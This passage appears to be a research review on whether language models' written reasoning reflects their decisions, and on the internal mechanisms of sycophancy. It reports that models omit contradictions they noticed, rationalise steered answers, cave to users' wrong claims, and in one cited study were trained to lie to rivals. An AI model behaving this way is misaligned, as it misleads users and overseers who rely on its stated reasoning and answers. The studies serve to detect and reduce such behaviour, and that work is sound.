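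Two other language models classified how the steered reasoning differed from the original. Their classifications agreed for 161 flips toward calling a tool, and 156 of these involved invented support or a constraint that the steered model acknowledged and then dismissed. The same was true of only 4 of 88 flips away from calling a tool, which mostly showed longer deliberation, wavering, or a fluent argument for the other action.

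The difference between the two directions probably reflects the task. To call a tool when none fits, a model has to invent something or override a constraint, but it can always find a reason to ask for more information. The flips are also limited evidence about early decisions, because Esakkiraja and colleagues derived their vector from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model reasoned. The vector could have shaped each sentence directly, rather than through a decision the model had already made.

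*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar rationalisation in ordinary instruction-trained models, using the same kind of continuous steering. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, in support of the answer the steering pushed it toward. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, few answers flipped.

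### Flaws that reach the reasoning but not the answer

A model can also state a problem plainly in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,200 mathematics problems with planted flaws. Some problems contained contradictory facts, and others included a worked solution with a mistake. The table gives the percentage of problems in which a model correctly pointed out the flaw, with and without an instruction to look for errors.

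| Model | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 |
| o3-mini | 14.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 |

In one problem, a skein of yarn holds 364 yards and Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, but the amount she uses is also given as 182 yards, which is half a skein. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 checked the numbers repeatedly, called them contradictory and decided to ignore the fraction. Its final answer gave a total of 364 yards and did not mention the conflict.

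Li and colleagues suspect that the same thing explains the low scores of o3-mini and o4-mini without the instruction, but they do not report how often any model noticed a flaw and omitted it. The gap between the two columns does not measure this, because a model that finds a flaw when told to look may never have noticed it otherwise. On the easier problems, R1's responses averaged 956 tokens for sound versions, 2,590 for flawed ones without the instruction, and 1,014 for flawed ones with it. This pattern would fit a model that notices a conflict and struggles to work around it, though length does not show what the reasoning contained.

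Yüksel and colleagues measured a related omission in twelve reasoning models (cited in Jeripity Venkata, 2026, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*). They planted signals in the prompts, and these signals influenced the models' answers. The models acknowledged the signals 87.5 percent of the time in their reasoning, but only 28.6 percent of the time in their final responses. A final response is usually a summary, so some omissions are expected. Leaving out a contradiction in the question is more serious, because the user cannot tell that the answer depends on which of the conflicting facts the model ignored.

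Sometimes a model's reasoning touches on the decisive fact but doesn't use it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. In one run, the model began to consider where the car was parked in its reasoning, then dropped the point and recommended walking.

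Jo also tried to read the model's leaning with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It did so in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that reasoning may overturn an early leaning late in the process, but the model was about to write "drive" in those runs, so the oracle may have been wrong. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the oracle could see the start of the recommendation, it identified "walk" in 2 of 16 runs when the question was open and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

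### Opposite answers with nearly the same reasoning

If written reasoning explains an answer, it should change when the answer changes. Jeripity Venkata tested this with 200 factual questions and documents that gave wrong answers. In one condition, the model saw its own earlier answer and then the document. In the other, the prompt included an instruction to rely on its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases across eight set-ups, a model accepted the document's answer in one condition and rejected it in the other. Some of the set-ups were the same model with thinking switched on or off.

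Jeripity Venkata scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were in meaning, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when the answer stayed the same, compared with 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same three facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki in both conditions, but in one it partly accepted a document that called him a politician and in the other it rejected the document.

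GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. The similarity between its paired reasoning texts was 0.132 lower when the answers were opposite, based on 12 pairs. In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, its reasoning included specific facts when the document came after its own earlier answer, and expressions of uncertainty when it was prompted to rely on its own knowledge. The other models had 3 to 13 pairs each, too few to rule out a similar but smaller effect.

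The method may understate how responsive the reasoning was. Before comparing texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" so that superficial framing would not affect the score. But the model had to decide whether to trust the document, and removing these phrases could hide that decision. Two texts could give the same facts about Seki but differ on whether the document is reliable.

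The reasoning rarely contradicted the answer outright, and a search of 2,263 responses that followed the document confirmed only one whose reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong. For models that expose their thinking separately, the thinking behind opposite answers was less similar (0.709) than the explanations shown to the user (0.787), mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jeripity Venkata did not observe internal representations, so the study's results cannot show whether an answer flipped because the model's belief changed or because it followed a different instruction.

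### Predicting an answer and having checked it

A model may still be deciding when its answer can already be predicted. Similarly, a person who thinks of an answer at once may still check it, even though an observer who guesses that the first answer will be the final one will usually be right. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) describes verification as checking a candidate answer when the solver knows what to check but not whether the candidate will pass.

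Suppose a model's first leaning survives checking 95 times in 100. A probe that reads only the first leaning will then predict the final answer with 95 percent accuracy, even if every check is genuine and would change the answer if it failed. A flat probe reading during a check doesn't prove that the check wasn't genuine either. Passing a check should raise the model's confidence, but if that confidence starts at 98 percent, it can rise by at most two percentage points.

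The commitment boundary has a related problem. When a check fails and the model changes its answer, the answer settles later, so the boundary will tend to fall later too. The text after the boundary will therefore consist mostly of checks that the answer passed, and in that text genuine checks look the same as empty ones.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to rule out genuine checking. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer in nine models on seven benchmarks, and compared it with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58.0 percent of the mismatches, the model kept writing while that probability barely changed. In 314 responses with such steps, the answer never changed during them. This result adds little evidence, because the researchers had selected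 the steps for showing almost no change.

In their other, stronger test, replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. The models evidently did not need that text to compute the answer. But removing a check that the answer would have passed also leaves accuracy unchanged, so the result does not show that the steps were not real checks.

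Reasoning text can still change a model's answer after the point where the model no longer needs more text to reach it. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. Altering half the numbers after that point changed the answer in 28 percent of runs, even though the earlier reasoning was intact. Altering half the numbers before it, with the later text removed, changed the answer in 73 percent.

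Models do not always reach the right answer early in their reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that two small Qwen models could rarely answer grade-school mathematics problems correctly after the first reasoning step, and that their accuracy rose gradually over the later steps.

Other answers are available early but are not stable. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, asked Olmo-3-7B models from three training stages for the answer at successive points in the working of long additions. The models often gave the right sum before any reasoning, did much worse partway through, and recovered near the end. By the halfway point, at most 18.8 percent of runs had reached a point after which the answer stayed right. As Dalton notes, interrupting a calculation can elicit a partial result, so the dip does not show that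 the model had lost the sum.

Dalton also found ten problems that two of these versions could solve without reasoning, but for which the earlier version had written faulty working. When given this working, the earlier version repeated its wrong answer on all ten problems, and the later version gave the same wrong answer on seven.

Cox and colleagues found the same vulnerability in the task where the early signal was strongest, which was judging whether statements contained anachronisms. Before five models wrote any reasoning, a probe could predict almost perfectly the answers they would give after their own reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.988 or higher. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of those answers.

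## Whether a model that gives in to a user still registers the error

A user can change a model's answer without giving any reason. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers a multiple-choice question with (D), helium. When the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", the model answers (B), hydrogen.

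Researchers have proposed two accounts of what happens in between. On the override account, the model's activations mark the user's claim as wrong, or even favour helium, but a later step produces hydrogen anyway. On the early-redirection account, the user's opinion reaches the end of the prompt before the model has retrieved any answer and steers retrieval toward hydrogen, so helium is not the leading answer at any layer.

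If a model forms its own answer and then overrides it to agree with the user, that would be a clear case of changing an answer to comply, and a probe might recover the suppressed answer. If the user's claim instead redirects the model's processing early on, there may be no suppressed answer to recover at the end of the prompt.

### A preference that shifts in the later layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to seven models of similar size from seven families. In each prompt, the user endorsed a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. These rates include questions the models could not answer anyway, and a model that guessed at random among the four options would match the user a quarter of the time.

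In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the scores $l$ of the four options from layer to layer. They rescaled the score of each option $x$ so that the leading option gets 1 and the last one gets 0:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}.$$

In Llama, the user's opinion made little difference in the first ten layers. Runs with and without the opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer dominated. In Qwen, the shift came around layer 22.

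Wang and colleagues report that, once the user has stated an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". That preference appears only in a separate run without the opinion. They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but the description fits their data poorly, because an override implies that the correct answer led at some layer and then lost its lead. The comparison between runs instead shows that the opinion prevented the preference from forming, as early redirection predicts.

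They also patched activations between the two runs at layer 32, Llama's last. Copying activations from the plain run into the opinion run cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36 percent, and copying them the other way raised agreement to 47 percent. Activations that close to the output largely determine the answer, however the model arrived at it, so these results can't show where the wrong preference came from.

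### Attention heads that respond to false claims

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) searched twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for a signal that the user is mistaken. In one set of prompts, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In another set, which uses different facts, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false.

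For each attention head, Pandey averaged the vector $a$ that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token, separately for wrong and right claims, and measured the size of the difference:

$$w = \lVert \bar{a}^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar{a}^{\,\text{right}} \rVert.$$

A head whose average output is the same for both kinds of claim scores zero. Pandey then compared the highest-scoring heads on the two tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same on both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the two tasks shared 40 to 87 percent of their top heads. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that did not involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15.

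Silencing the 13 shared heads raised Gemma's agreement with mistaken users from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy on the true-or-false task, which went from 69 to 70 percent. Silencing random heads with output weights of the same size shifted the balance between agreeing and disagreeing less than a sixth as much. Pandey concludes that when these models give in to a user, they "register the error and agree anyway".

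The silencing result is good evidence that the heads help Gemma disagree with a mistaken user. The 53-point rise in agreement comes from prompts on which the intact model had disagreed. On the 28 percent where it had already agreed, removing a signal that supports disagreement would not change the answer. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the signal was present on those prompts.

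The stable accuracy also complicates Pandey's conclusion. If the model relied on these heads to detect falsehoods, silencing them should have made it worse at the true-or-false task. Either the model has another way of detecting falsehoods, or the heads carry something that comes after the judgement, such as a leaning toward "no". Pandey's analysis of the shared direction fits such a leaning, since one end promotes words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other promotes "yes", "yep" and "agreed". Heads that prepare a rejection would rank highly on both tasks even if the model had judged the claim elsewhere.

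### Looking only at the prompts where the model gave in

The override account holds only if there is an error signal on the prompts where the model agreed with a mistaken user. Pandey ranked heads using all the prompts with a wrong opinion, whether or not the model agreed with it. Gemma-2-2B disagreed with the user on 72 percent of these prompts and Llama-3.3-70B on 96.5 percent, so the signal could come mostly or entirely from prompts where the models disagreed.

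Qwen3-8B is an exception because it agreed with the mistaken user on every held-out prompt. A probe trained to separate right from wrong opinions in this model also separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. If the model agreed just as uniformly on the prompts used to train the probe, its activations differed between mistaken and correct users, but its answers did not. This is the closest Pandey's data come to showing an error that the model registers but does not express.

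Qwen3-8B's agreement with mistaken users may not be sycophancy, though, because the model scored 50 percent on the true-or-false task, the same as guessing. A model that said "yes" or "true" to everything would also score 50 percent and would agree with every mistaken user without deferring to anyone. Pandey counts the unchanged score after silencing the shared heads as preserved accuracy, but the model was already at chance. Silencing those heads also lowered Qwen's agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma, so the same kind of head does not play the same role in every model.

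One of Pandey's analyses separates prompts where the model gave in from prompts where it resisted. It applies the logit lens to three models and, at each layer, subtracts the average log-odds on the first group from the average on the second. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the final layer. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 6.6 and fell to 3.5. Pandey interprets this rise and fall as detection followed by an override.

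However, a large difference in the middle layers means the two groups of prompts had already separated there. If the model had favoured the right response in both groups and a later step had overridden it in one, the difference should have been small in the middle layers and grown toward the end. The difference did grow until the last layer in Llama-3.1-70B, but Pandey sees no distinct override in that model, and a gradual separation would produce the same growth. Plotting the average for only the prompts where the model gave in would show whether the model ever favoured the right response on them.

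Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, made a better comparison by keeping the model's response the same. They contrasted sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, in which the user is right, and found separate directions for the two that they could steer independently. Since the model agrees in both cases, the difference cannot be just a leaning toward "yes" or "no". It could still reflect less familiar wording rather than a recognised error, because false claims tend to combine words in less familiar ways than true ones.

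### Heads that persist after training

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but differ in their later training. Pandey found that agreement with mistaken users fell from 39 percent in the older model to 3.5 percent in the newer one, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 changed little, from 57 to 51. Removing the direction that separates wrong from right opinions raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. Part of this difference arises because the newer model started from a lower rate, but its increase was also larger as a share of the maximum possible increase, at about 28 percent compared with 17.

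Pandey then trained two smaller models on 1,000 pairs of responses, rewarding them for correcting mistaken users and agreeing with correct ones. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC of a probe trained on user opinions and tested on true and false statements changed by no more than 0.026.

Pandey takes these results to mean that training masks the mechanism without removing it. The results show that sycophancy can fall a long way while the activations that distinguish true from false claims stay much the same. But a model that has learned to correct mistaken users still has to detect their mistakes, so both accounts predict that an error signal would survive this training. Its survival therefore doesn't show that the model registered the error when it used to give in.

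### An opinion that arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues traced only prompts on which the model gave in. They started with 2,476 questions in science, medicine and engineering and kept those that the model could answer reliably, even when they exchanged the letters or the texts of the options. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least one wrong opinion could change the answer to 32.8 percent of the remaining questions. For these questions, they compared three versions of the prompt:

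| Version | Change to the prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | (D), helium |
| Opinion | The user says "I believe the answer is (B)" | (B), hydrogen |
| Label swap | Helium and hydrogen exchange letters | (B), helium |

The label swap is a control. Like the user's opinion, it moves the model's output from D to B, but after the swap B is correct and no user has stated an opinion. A process that appears in both altered versions is probably part of ordinary answering. If it appears only in the opinion version, it is probably involved in the opinion's effect on the output.

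Chen and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. They measured the plain run's lead in logits for its own answer over the changed answer, and calculated what fraction of the lost lead each patch restored. For example, if D leads by 4 in the plain run, trails by 2 in the opinion run and leads by 1 after patching, the patch has restored 3 of the 6 logits lost, or 0.5. Okamoto and Sarti used the same kind of ratio to trace a partner's expertise.

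In Llama, patching into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the last token does not hold an answer before layer 17. In the opinion run, patching began to restore the right answer around layer 12, so something at the last token was already pushing the model toward hydrogen several layers before it held either answer. The order was the same in Mistral-7B, where retrieval started after layer 17, and in Gemma-2-9B, where it started after layer 27.

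Patching individual attention heads revealed two groups. Heads from layer 17 onward that mattered in the opinion run also mattered in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85 between their effects in the two runs. These heads appear to retrieve answers in general. Some earlier heads had a strong effect only when the user had stated an opinion, and Chen and colleagues call them opinion heads. Linear probes could read the user's answer from the opinion heads but read the correct answer poorly. Probes on the later heads could read the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

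On the selected prompts, Llama adopted the user's answer 100 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of its four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run, that rate fell to 13.5 percent. The signal was more spread out in the other two models. With ten heads replaced, Mistral still adopted the user's answer in 18.6 percent of cases and Gemma in 23.0 percent.

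Ablation sets a head's output to zero, so it needs no second run to copy from. Ablating a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by up to 44 points and lowered it on plain prompts by at most 6. The largest gains from a single head were 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma. Ablating a small set of heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy and lowered accuracy on plain prompts only slightly.

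The heads also appear in the base version of Llama, before instruction training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, but the early heads had more than twice the effect in the instruction-trained version. The late retrieval heads were almost unchanged. Instruction training thus seems to amplify an existing response to a stated answer. This comparison used only the sentence "The answer is (B)", so the heads respond even without an identifiable user or a request for approval.

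### Why the logit lens misses the early step

Chen and colleagues also applied the logit lens and got much the same result as Wang and colleagues. Every option's probability stayed near 25 percent until layer 16, and then that of the user's answer rose sharply. On this evidence alone, the user's opinion would seem to have no effect before then.

Leaving aside a rescaling step, the logit lens calculates hydrogen's lead over helium as

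$$(u_B - u_D) \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at the last token and $u_B$ and $u_D$ are the model's output vectors for the two letters. Suppose the user's opinion adds a vector $r$ to $h$. If $r$ is at right angles to $u_B - u_D$, hydrogen's lead does not change, and the logit lens cannot detect the addition.

A later attention head can still use it. Such a head gives each earlier token $j$ a score of

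$$s_j = h^\top W h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is that token's activation vector and $W$ is a matrix that the model learned in training. Adding $r$ changes the score by $r^\top W h_j$, which can be larger for the hydrogen option than for the helium one. The head then attends more to hydrogen and copies its letter to the last token, and only then does the logit lens show a shift. A late shift is therefore compatible with an early cause, and the layer where Wang and colleagues saw the answers diverge does not count against early redirection.

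The early vector could be a pointer to the option that the user named, or it could be the answer itself in a form that the logit lens can't read. To test this, Chen and colleagues copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions. An encoded answer should still affect the output in the new prompt, but a pointer should have little effect because the option it points to isn't there. Copying a retrieval head's output made the other question's wrong answer considerably more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, which favours the pointer explanation. The evidence is indirect, because an early head's signal also has to pass through more layers before it reaches the output.

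Opinion heads do more than repeat a letter or word. In one test, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", which shares no words with the answer option, and eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the original experiment. The overlap was also eight of ten for open-ended trivia questions and for conversations in which the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had answered correctly.

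*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar redirection with persuasive passages instead of bare opinions. In Llama-3, one attention head in layer 17 had the strongest effect. Chen and colleagues place the start of retrieval in the same layer. This head copies whichever option it attends to, and when persuasion succeeded, its output switched abruptly from the correct option to the promoted one. Sun and colleagues found comparable heads in models from three other families and traced the change to earlier heads that respond to persuasive keywords.

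They locate the decisive change in the activations of the options, while Chen and colleagues locate it at the last token. In the formula for the attention score, the first is a change to $h_j$ and the second is a change to $h$. Either change would redirect the head's attention, and both could occur in a single prompt.

### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also express doubt without proposing another answer. Chen and colleagues had the user reply to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama abandoned its answer on 38.6 percent of the screened questions and Mistral on 10.7 percent. Gemma did so on 0.8 percent, too few to analyse.

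When the user expressed doubt instead of proposing an answer, only four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same. Some of the others had opposed the user's answer when one was proposed, but contributed to the change of answer when the user expressed doubt. Probes could read the original, correct answer from several of these heads after the user had expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer, which allows another to replace it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same kind of reversal, found that the heads responsible for it attend strongly to the user's words of doubt.

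This resembles an override more than anything in the hydrogen example does, because the heads represent the correct answer while the model is abandoning it. But every conversation in the experiment began with the model answering correctly, so the heads may represent the model's earlier answer without any indication that it is true. Including conversations that began with a wrong answer would show whether the heads track the correct answer or the earlier one.

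### How far both accounts can be true

A model can register that the user is wrong without retrieving the right answer. If it registers that hydrogen is wrong, three options remain. The activations at the helium option might still mark it as correct, but that information never reaches the last token if the retrieval heads attend to hydrogen. Chen and colleagues probed head outputs at the last token, so they did not test for an error signal elsewhere in the prompt.

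The two tasks also ask different kinds of questions, so agreeing with a false claim in Pandey's task and choosing a wrong option in Chen and colleagues' task could depend on different steps. Pandey's user asks "Am I correct?", and the model needs only a signal that the claim is false to answer "no". Chen and colleagues' question requires the model to select an answer.

The two experiments also isolate different effects. Pandey compares wrong opinions with right ones, which cancels out whatever the two have in common, including the fact that the user has named an answer. Chen and colleagues compare prompts that state an opinion with prompts that don't, so their method picks up what Pandey's removes. This may explain why ablating Pandey's heads makes Gemma-2-2B agree more with mistaken users, whereas ablating Chen and colleagues' heads makes models agree less. Pandey's heads may support an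 objection while Chen and colleagues' promote the user's choice, and the answer would then depend on which set has more influence.

No experiment has shown this competition within one model on the same prompts. Gemma-2-9B would suit such a test because both studies include it. If the heads Pandey identified still signalled an error on prompts where the heads Chen and colleagues identified had redirected the answer, both accounts would be partly right.

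Current evidence favors early redirection for short multiple-choice questions where the user names an answer. Chen and colleagues studied the prompts where the model gave in, controlled for ordinary changes of answer, and reversed most of the effect by intervening before retrieval. Pandey's results make it likely that the models often have a usable signal that a claim is false, but they do not establish that the signal is present when the models agree with that claim.

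### Deference to the user or use of the prompt

Even if a model does override an error signal, it may not be trying to please anyone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave four models (two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) factual questions along with a user's wrong belief. The models were told either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. A separate check confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that information.

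If a model overrides its internal belief to win the user's approval, the override should weaken when the user can't see the answer. The result counts against this version of the override account, though training could have produced a habit of agreeing whether or not the user sees the answer.

Shapira and colleagues also identified 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B that supported giving in to users, and set them to zero. They did the same with a separate set in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these sources would have corrected a wrong answer. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they used new examples of sycophancy.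 This suggests that the weights selected for sycophancy and those selected for reliable sources are related but far from identical.

This is consistent with early redirection, in which a user's claim influences the answer through the same mechanisms as other information in the prompt. It also suggests that ablating opinion heads might stop a model from using a user's correct claims. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy when the user states no opinion and when the user is wrong, but not when the user is right. Separating the pressure a user's claim exerts from its value as evidence requires other experiments.

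### A single weight matrix

Other work locates sycophancy in neither group of attention heads. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification* (2026), attributes it to one weight matrix in the small network that processes each token separately. Any such matrix is a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each component detects one direction in the input, $v_i$, and writes another, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Noël weakened the strongest component of one matrix in each of eleven instruction-trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and sycophancy fell by 31 to 77 points in ten of them. Strengthening the component raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

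The exception was Mistral-7B. Noël predicted from its weights alone that the edit would fail, because no single component dominated. Chen and colleagues likewise found the opinion signal spread over more heads in Mistral than in Llama, although they found the same in Gemma-2-9B.

A single matrix can control sycophancy even if a chain of attention heads carries the user's opinion, because disabling any necessary component stops the behaviour, wherever it begins. Noël's edit also changes how the model processes every token, including those in the user's sentence, so it could weaken the opinion before any attention head carries it to the end of the prompt. Sun and colleagues found that the networks that process each token separately had much less effect than attention heads, but they restored one component's output from a clean run and did not change the weights.

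The size of the effect shows that the matrix affects whether the model gives in, but not whether the model had registered an error, since weakening either an override or an early opinion signal would reduce sycophancy. Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that aggressive edits also affect the model's other capabilities in ways that do not scale smoothly with the size of the edit. In one small model, Gemma-4-E2B, an edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

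### Facts and opinions

The mechanism may also depend on what the user and the model disagree about. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two kinds of conversation. In one, the user makes a false claim and the model corrects it. In the other, the user states a strong opinion and the model takes a neutral position. In both, the user then pushes back, and the model either holds its position or gives in.

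Baez and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that did not, and tested each probe on both kinds of conversation. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training data | Test data | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

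In Gemma, probes trained on either factual or opinion conversations worked nearly as well on the other kind. In Llama, a probe trained on factual conversations did little better than chance on opinion conversations. Steering showed the same difference between the models. The directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma, where 1 means identical, and −0.11 in Llama. Steering Llama with the opinion direction changed its rate of giving in on opinions by 59 points, compared with 19 points for the factual direction.

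Llama's result resembles one of Pandey's. In five models, Pandey found that some of the same heads ranked highly for factual errors and for contested opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", but the directions for the two were almost perpendicular. A head can therefore be involved in both without carrying the same signal for each. Gemma-3-12B doesn't fit this pattern, and with only two models in the comparison, it is unclear whether Llama or Gemma is more typical.

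The distinction helps reduce sycophancy. Steering Llama along one combined direction reduced sycophancy to, at best, 11 percent on facts and 14 percent on opinions, within a limit on how many replies became unclassifiable. Using the two directions separately lowered those best rates to 9 and 7 percent.

These probes cannot distinguish override from early redirection, because Baez and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the model's reply. By then the text already contains the agreement or the refusal, so a probe can detect that the model gave in whether or not the model registered the error before it began to write.

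## Conversations that change the representation itself

Most sycophancy experiments last only a message or two, which leaves little time for a probe trained on isolated questions to become inaccurate. In a longer conversation, the same probe can start to rank false answers above true ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers, then tracked its readings through conversations about consciousness and spiritual energy. By the end, the readings had reversed for questions about the topic under discussion but not for basic science questions.

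### A direction for factuality

A model may represent "Yes" and "No" differently regardless of the question, and a probe meant to detect truth could detect that difference instead. To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each yes-or-no question so that the opposite answer was correct, then filtered the results by hand. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and should have the same answer in any conversation. Others, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), were about the topic of a particular conversation.

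Each question appeared once with "Yes" and once with "No", as if Gemma had given that answer. The researchers recorded the residual stream while Gemma processed the answer, which let them study answers it would not have chosen. They trained a logistic regression on 90 percent of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual.

If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's log-odds that answer $a$ to question $q$ is factual, the margin score for a set of questions is

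$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the other one. Suppose a set has two questions. Before a conversation, the factual answers score 3 and 1 and the false ones −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 2 = 7. Afterwards, the factual answers score −1 and −2 and the false ones 2 and −1. The margin is now −3 − 1 = −4, and the probe ranks both pairs the wrong way round.

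If a conversation lowers all four scores equally, the margin stays the same. This is useful because the consciousness conversation both pushed every answer somewhat toward "non-factual" and reversed the answers' order. But the margin is a sum, so a few strong reversals can make it negative even if the answers to most questions are still in the right order.

### Opposite day

In the first test, a short prompt, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The instruction shrank the gap between factual and non-factual answers, and the examples reversed it. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. Gemma's accuracy on the generic questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, in line with the user's request for opposite answers.

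The prompt contains no evidence about science, so a change of belief is an unlikely explanation. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the direction tracked which answer was appropriate to give. In ordinary conversations the appropriate answer is usually the true one, so a probe trained only on them cannot separate the two.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated this problem in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be reading either. With rivals they are always opposite, so the same probe must satisfy

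$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Jayabahu tested a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. The true bit was still available in the model's activations on rival trials. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 at reading it. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on the same activations, but this low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, and it may have only read a copy of the bit in the prompt.

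Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labelled with their real answers, and used the retrained direction to follow the longer conversations.

### Reversals in longer conversations

One conversation was a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The other was a role play in which a model describes the power of chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. Other models had written both conversations, but Lampinen and colleagues inserted them into Gemma's context as if Gemma had taken part.

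The probe's margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions and became negative for questions about the topic. Gemma's stated answers also changed, and the table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
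| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

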